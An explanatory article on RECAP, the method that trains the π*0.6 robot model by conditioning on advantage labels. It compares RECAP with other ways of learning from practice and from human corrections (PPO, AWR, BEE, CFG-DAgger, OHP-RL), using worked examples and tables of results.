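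π*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. It controls two arms and sends them 50 commands a second. It generates these commands in short sequences by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into movements. The probability of a movement is hard to compute with flow matching, so policy gradients are hard to use. RECAP, the training method, instead gives the policy the advantage of each action as text input.

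### From attempts to advantages

The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and then from demonstrations of one task. After that, it practises in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. People judge the quality of each attempt, and the researchers turn the judgements into a single label, success or failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
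2. A value model trains on all the data collected for the task so far and learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The researchers use the value model to estimate the advantage of each action, and train the policy on the results.

Every step costs 1, and a failed attempt incurs a large extra penalty. The value of a position is therefore minus the number of steps left if the attempt is going to succeed, and much lower if it is going to fail. The researchers scale values by the longest attempt at the task, so that they lie between −1 and 0. The advantage looks 50 steps, or one second, ahead:

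A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the longest attempt at a task takes 600 steps, and the value rises from −0.40 to −0.30 over 50 steps. On the same scale, the 50 steps cost 50/600, or 0.083, so the advantage is

−0.083 + 0.10 = +0.017

The value model predicted 240 more steps at first and 180 after the robot had taken 50 steps. The robot had made 60 steps' worth of progress in those 50 steps, so it was 10 steps ahead. Dividing 10 by 600 gives about 0.017.

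Values also reflect the risk of failure. If success would take 180 more steps and failure counts as −1, a value of −0.40 corresponds to a one-in-seven chance of failure. Steadying a cup that is about to fall can therefore have a positive advantage even if it brings the robot no closer to finishing.

RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold that depends on the task. The action in the example would be positive with a threshold of 0.01 but negative with a threshold of 0.02, even though it was better than the value model predicted. During practice, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts was positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raised it until only about 10% was positive, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

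Because the researchers set the threshold so that a fixed percentage of actions fall above it, an equal error in every advantage doesn't change the labels, though errors that rank actions in the wrong order can.

### Training on "Advantage: positive"

The researchers add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input before each recorded action. The policy learns by ordinary imitation to reproduce the action that followed the text. When the robot works on its own, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", so the policy imitates the better actions in its training data. Failed attempts also help by teaching the policy which actions go with the negative label.

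The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

π(a | positive) = π(a) · P(positive | a) / P(positive)

Suppose a robot picks up shirts by the collar 20% of the time and by the sleeve 80% of the time. The value model labels 80% of the collar grasps and 30% of the sleeve grasps as positive, so 40% of all grasps are positive. With the positive label in its input, the policy grasps the collar 40% of the time (0.20 × 0.80 / 0.40).

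During training, the researchers leave out the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns its ordinary behaviour. They can then exaggerate the difference between ordinary and positive behaviour. If they square the factor by which the label changes each probability, the share of collar grasps rises to 64%. Amin and colleagues found that exaggerating the difference strongly could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they kept the settings moderate whenever they used this method.

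Like Deep COACH's ratings, the labels don't record the size of the advantage. They also can't make the policy choose an action that isn't in its data, such as separating two cardboard sheets that are stuck together, so an expert may have to take over and demonstrate it.

### Why corrections always count as positive

RECAP labels every action by the expert as positive, whatever the value model predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they also acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In their view, takeovers mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find, but don't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

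The fixed label can therefore have the wrong sign. Suppose an operator takes over and spends a second assessing the situation while the value stays at −0.50. In the 600-step task, that second has an advantage of −0.083, which RECAP would normally label negative. Because a person was in control, RECAP labels it positive, which teaches the policy to hesitate.

Relying on the value model's labels could also cause mistakes. An expert operator may have to back the arm away from the espresso machine before trying again. If the value model was trained on few such retreats, it may score this one as lost progress and give it a negative label. The policy would then learn to avoid the manoeuvre the operator was demonstrating. Amin and colleagues do not report how often either mistake occurs.

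Takeovers may also distort the value model. An attempt that an expert rescues can end in success, and the whole attempt, including the robot's actions before the takeover, can enter the training data. The value model may then learn that the position before the takeover usually leads to success, even though the robot would have failed without help. The mistake that led to that position would look less serious than it was.

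### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, which is the number of successful attempts per hour. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them has a throughput of 18. The table compares the final model with the one trained only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by about 50% |
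| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput roughly doubled |

The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs show that the robot can keep working, but the researchers didn't use them to compare training methods.

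### The comparison with PPO and weighted regression

Amin and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on the same practice data from the T-shirts and shorts task. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher advantages. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. PPO and AWR brought little if any improvement over the model trained with demonstrations. AWR's policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower.

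All three methods used advantages from the value model, so RECAP's lead probably came from using them better, not from better estimates. AWR gives little weight to poor actions, so it learns little from them, while RECAP trains on them with a different label. PPO needs probabilities that flow matching doesn't provide, so the researchers approximated them. They also had to restrict PPO's updates tightly to keep training stable, because PPO is designed for data from the current policy and this data came from earlier ones.

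The methods also started from different models. PPO and AWR started from π0.6, an earlier version without advantage labels, while RECAP started from a model that had already learned to use the labels during pre-training. The comparison therefore favours the whole RECAP procedure and does not isolate the last stage of training. It also does not measure the effect of corrections, because the T-shirts and shorts data contained none.

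### What came from corrections and what from practice

The amount of correction data varied by task.

| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

Practice without takeovers raised throughput on the T-shirts and shorts task by about 50% over two rounds, although the policy's success rate had been high from the start. People still labelled the attempts as successes or failures. The researchers didn't collect corrections because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard for the expert to correct it. This suggests that takeovers are most useful early in training, while the expert is clearly better than the policy.

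The largest gains came on tasks where the robot learned from both practice and corrections. No experiment removed the corrections while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed. The tasks also differed in difficulty and room for improvement, so comparing gains across tasks can't isolate the effect of corrections either.

In another experiment, Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of RECAP, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. They write in the main text that the robot learned this without any intervention data, but in the appendix they list 658 correction episodes for the experiment, along with about 1,000 autonomous ones. Until they explain the difference, the result can't be credited to practice alone.

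### A value model that sees one moment

RECAP's labels for autonomous actions depend on the value model, and value models can rank individual steps poorly, as the tests on maths solutions showed. Amin and colleagues give examples where predicted values fall when the robot makes a mistake, but they don't measure how often the advantages have the right sign.

In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest that errors probably arise in part because robot value models usually assess a single moment. One image may not show whether a cup is moving towards the machine or slipping out of the gripper. Adding several past images was not enough, because a single target number per moment gave the value model little information about how scenes change. So they also trained it to predict a compressed version of the next image.

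On a simulated benchmark, Fei and colleagues replaced the ordinary value model in a version of PPO. The success rate of π0.5, another Physical Intelligence model, rose from 90.9% to 91.9% in familiar settings and from 49.3% to 64.4% in unfamiliar ones. For a second robot model, the gain in unfamiliar settings was less than one percentage point. They also trained π0.5 with RECAP on seven real-robot tasks and report better results than with ordinary value models. Success rates are only indirect evidence about advantages, but the result fits the idea that a single image leaves out information the value model needs.

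### BEE and the reliability of each movement

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats some parts of a correction as more reliable than others. For example, an operator plugging in a phone charger may always turn one joint by nearly the same amount but move another differently each time. BEE holds the robot more strictly to the consistent movement than to the variable one.

It leaves the main robot model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the movements that the model proposes. A separate correction model learns from takeovers how a person would change each proposal. For each part of the movement, it predicts an average correction and a standard deviation σ. The small policy then tries to maximise the predicted reward while keeping the average of

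( (policy's movement − predicted human movement) / σ )²

below a fixed limit. In the charger task, σ was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. The same departure from the human's movement therefore counted about nine times as much on the consistent joint.

The researchers gave each method the same number of episodes on the robot. One of the other methods was RL Token, a 2026 method by seven authors, six of whom also worked on the RECAP paper. It also adjusts a robot model's actions without changing the model itself, but when a person takes over, it stores the person's action in place of the one the model proposed. Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version of RL Token because no public code was available.

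| Task | Original model | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl, in simulation | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials. For the charger and the cloth, the trials covered only the final phase, where precision matters most. RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data, so its low score is partly due to slow learning.

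Zhao and colleagues also trained the original model to imitate the corrections, and its success rate on the charger task fell from 90% to 63.3%. This suggests that not every correction should be treated as a good example, although RECAP differs from plain imitation because it also learns from labelled autonomous attempts. Zhao and colleagues did not test BEE against RECAP.

Consistency is also an imperfect guide to quality. If an operator always makes the same mistake, BEE will treat the movement as reliable and hold the policy close to it, because σ reflects the variance of the corrections and not their bias. An operator may also vary a movement because several ways of doing it work equally well, and relaxing the limit is then the right response. Zhao and colleagues add that the predicted σ is less reliable where there are few corrections.

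### Pairing each correction with what it replaced

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same corrections. The robot had to pick up an Ethernet cable, pass it from one arm to the other and plug it in.

The operators collected corrections using a procedure called Rollback. When the robot was close to failing, the operator paused it, moved it back to an earlier position and showed it a better way to continue. The team kept both the robot's original continuation and the human one. Because both start from the same state, the policy's behavior can be compared directly with a better alternative.

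The first method, human-gated DAgger, imitates demonstrations and corrections and ignores the robot's own actions. The second, CFG-DAgger, labels the human's continuation positive and the robot's negative, then trains the policy with these labels in its input. It needs no value model because the operator in effect supplies the sign of the advantage, as the trainers did in COACH. The third is a modified version of RECAP. It labels corrections positive, as the original does, but uses no negative label and leaves failed attempts out of policy training, because the team found this worked better.

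With the full data, CFG-DAgger succeeded in 21 of 30 trials (70%) and RECAP in 18 of 30 (60%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. CFG-DAgger completed an average of 2.7 of the task's three stages, against 2.0 for RECAP, and did better than both other methods after each of the three rounds of data collection. The results suggest that an operator's direct labels can work at least as well as a value model's estimates on this task. They don't show that the original RECAP would have done worse than CFG-DAgger, because the policy in the modified version was never trained on the robot's rejected actions.

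Operators' labels can also be wrong. If an operator moves the robot back further than necessary, CFG-DAgger marks everything the robot originally did from that point as negative, even though the first part may have been good.

Researchers could use rollback to check such labels. They could run the policy several times from the earlier position and several times from the end of the human correction, then compare the success rates, as VinePPO does with unfinished maths solutions. Neither the RECAP nor the BEE experiments include this comparison.

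The report on *Meituan-Robotics-0* also gives evidence that imitating corrections can help. Two robot models trained only on 400 demonstrations of garment folding never succeeded at the task. After also training on 400 correction episodes, both succeeded in some trials. The corrections doubled the number of training episodes, so more demonstrations might also have helped. The result contrasts with the charger experiment, where imitation made the policy worse. In that experiment, the original model already succeeded 90% of the time and had far fewer corrections to learn from. Imitating corrections may help more when a policy usually fails.

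### Takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also mean simply that the operator preferred their own action to the robot's. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records both actions and trains the policy to move towards the operator's and away from the robot's. This requires less of the operator than imitation does, because their action only has to be better than the robot's, not the best possible.

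The method also reduces the weight of a correction once the policy has caught up. A critic, which predicts the total reward after an action, supplies the target for the weight:

weight = σ( Q(human action) − Q(current policy's action) )

Here σ is the logistic function, so the weight equals a Bradley-Terry probability. It is 0.5 if the critic rates the two actions equally, and lower if the critic rates the policy's action higher. In RECAP, by contrast, an old correction stays labeled positive even if the policy later learns a better action.

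Mo and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm and compared it with other methods, including SiLRI, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections.

| Task | Imitation of corrections only | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 66% | 68% |

Operators then deliberately made their corrections less precise, moving the arm away from danger but no longer guiding it towards the goal. On the sandbag task, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This supports treating rough takeovers as preferences, though the evidence comes from one task.

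The changing weight had a smaller effect than the formula might suggest. On the bell task, a weight fixed at 0.5 gave a success rate of 76%. When Mo and colleagues instead trained the weight towards 0.5 on corrected states and towards 0 elsewhere, without using the critic, the policy succeeded every time, taking 3.0 seconds on average compared with 2.4 for the full method. Most of the gain in success therefore came from limiting the corrections to situations where people had intervened.

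The critic can undervalue corrections that people make for reasons the reward leaves out. In the bell task, operators wanted the arm to come down from above because an approach from the side could tip the bell over, but the reward only recorded whether the arm had pressed the bell. If a sideways approach succeeded just as often, the critic would rate both approaches equally, and the method would give less weight to the operator's correction. Mo and colleagues nevertheless found that the critic gave corrections the most weight near the bell, where side-on contact was most likely to cause failure.

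None of these methods collects the operator's reason for taking over. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the operator adds a short explanation, such as that a mug should stay upright while the robot puts it down. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recorded movements into a rule with a condition for when it applies, and the system checks the rule against the other corrections of the same kind. The robot model then proposes several movements, and the system chooses the one that best follows the rule, without changing the model. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real-world tasks was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also worked with objects in new positions and in new scenes, where a recorded arm movement might no longer fit.
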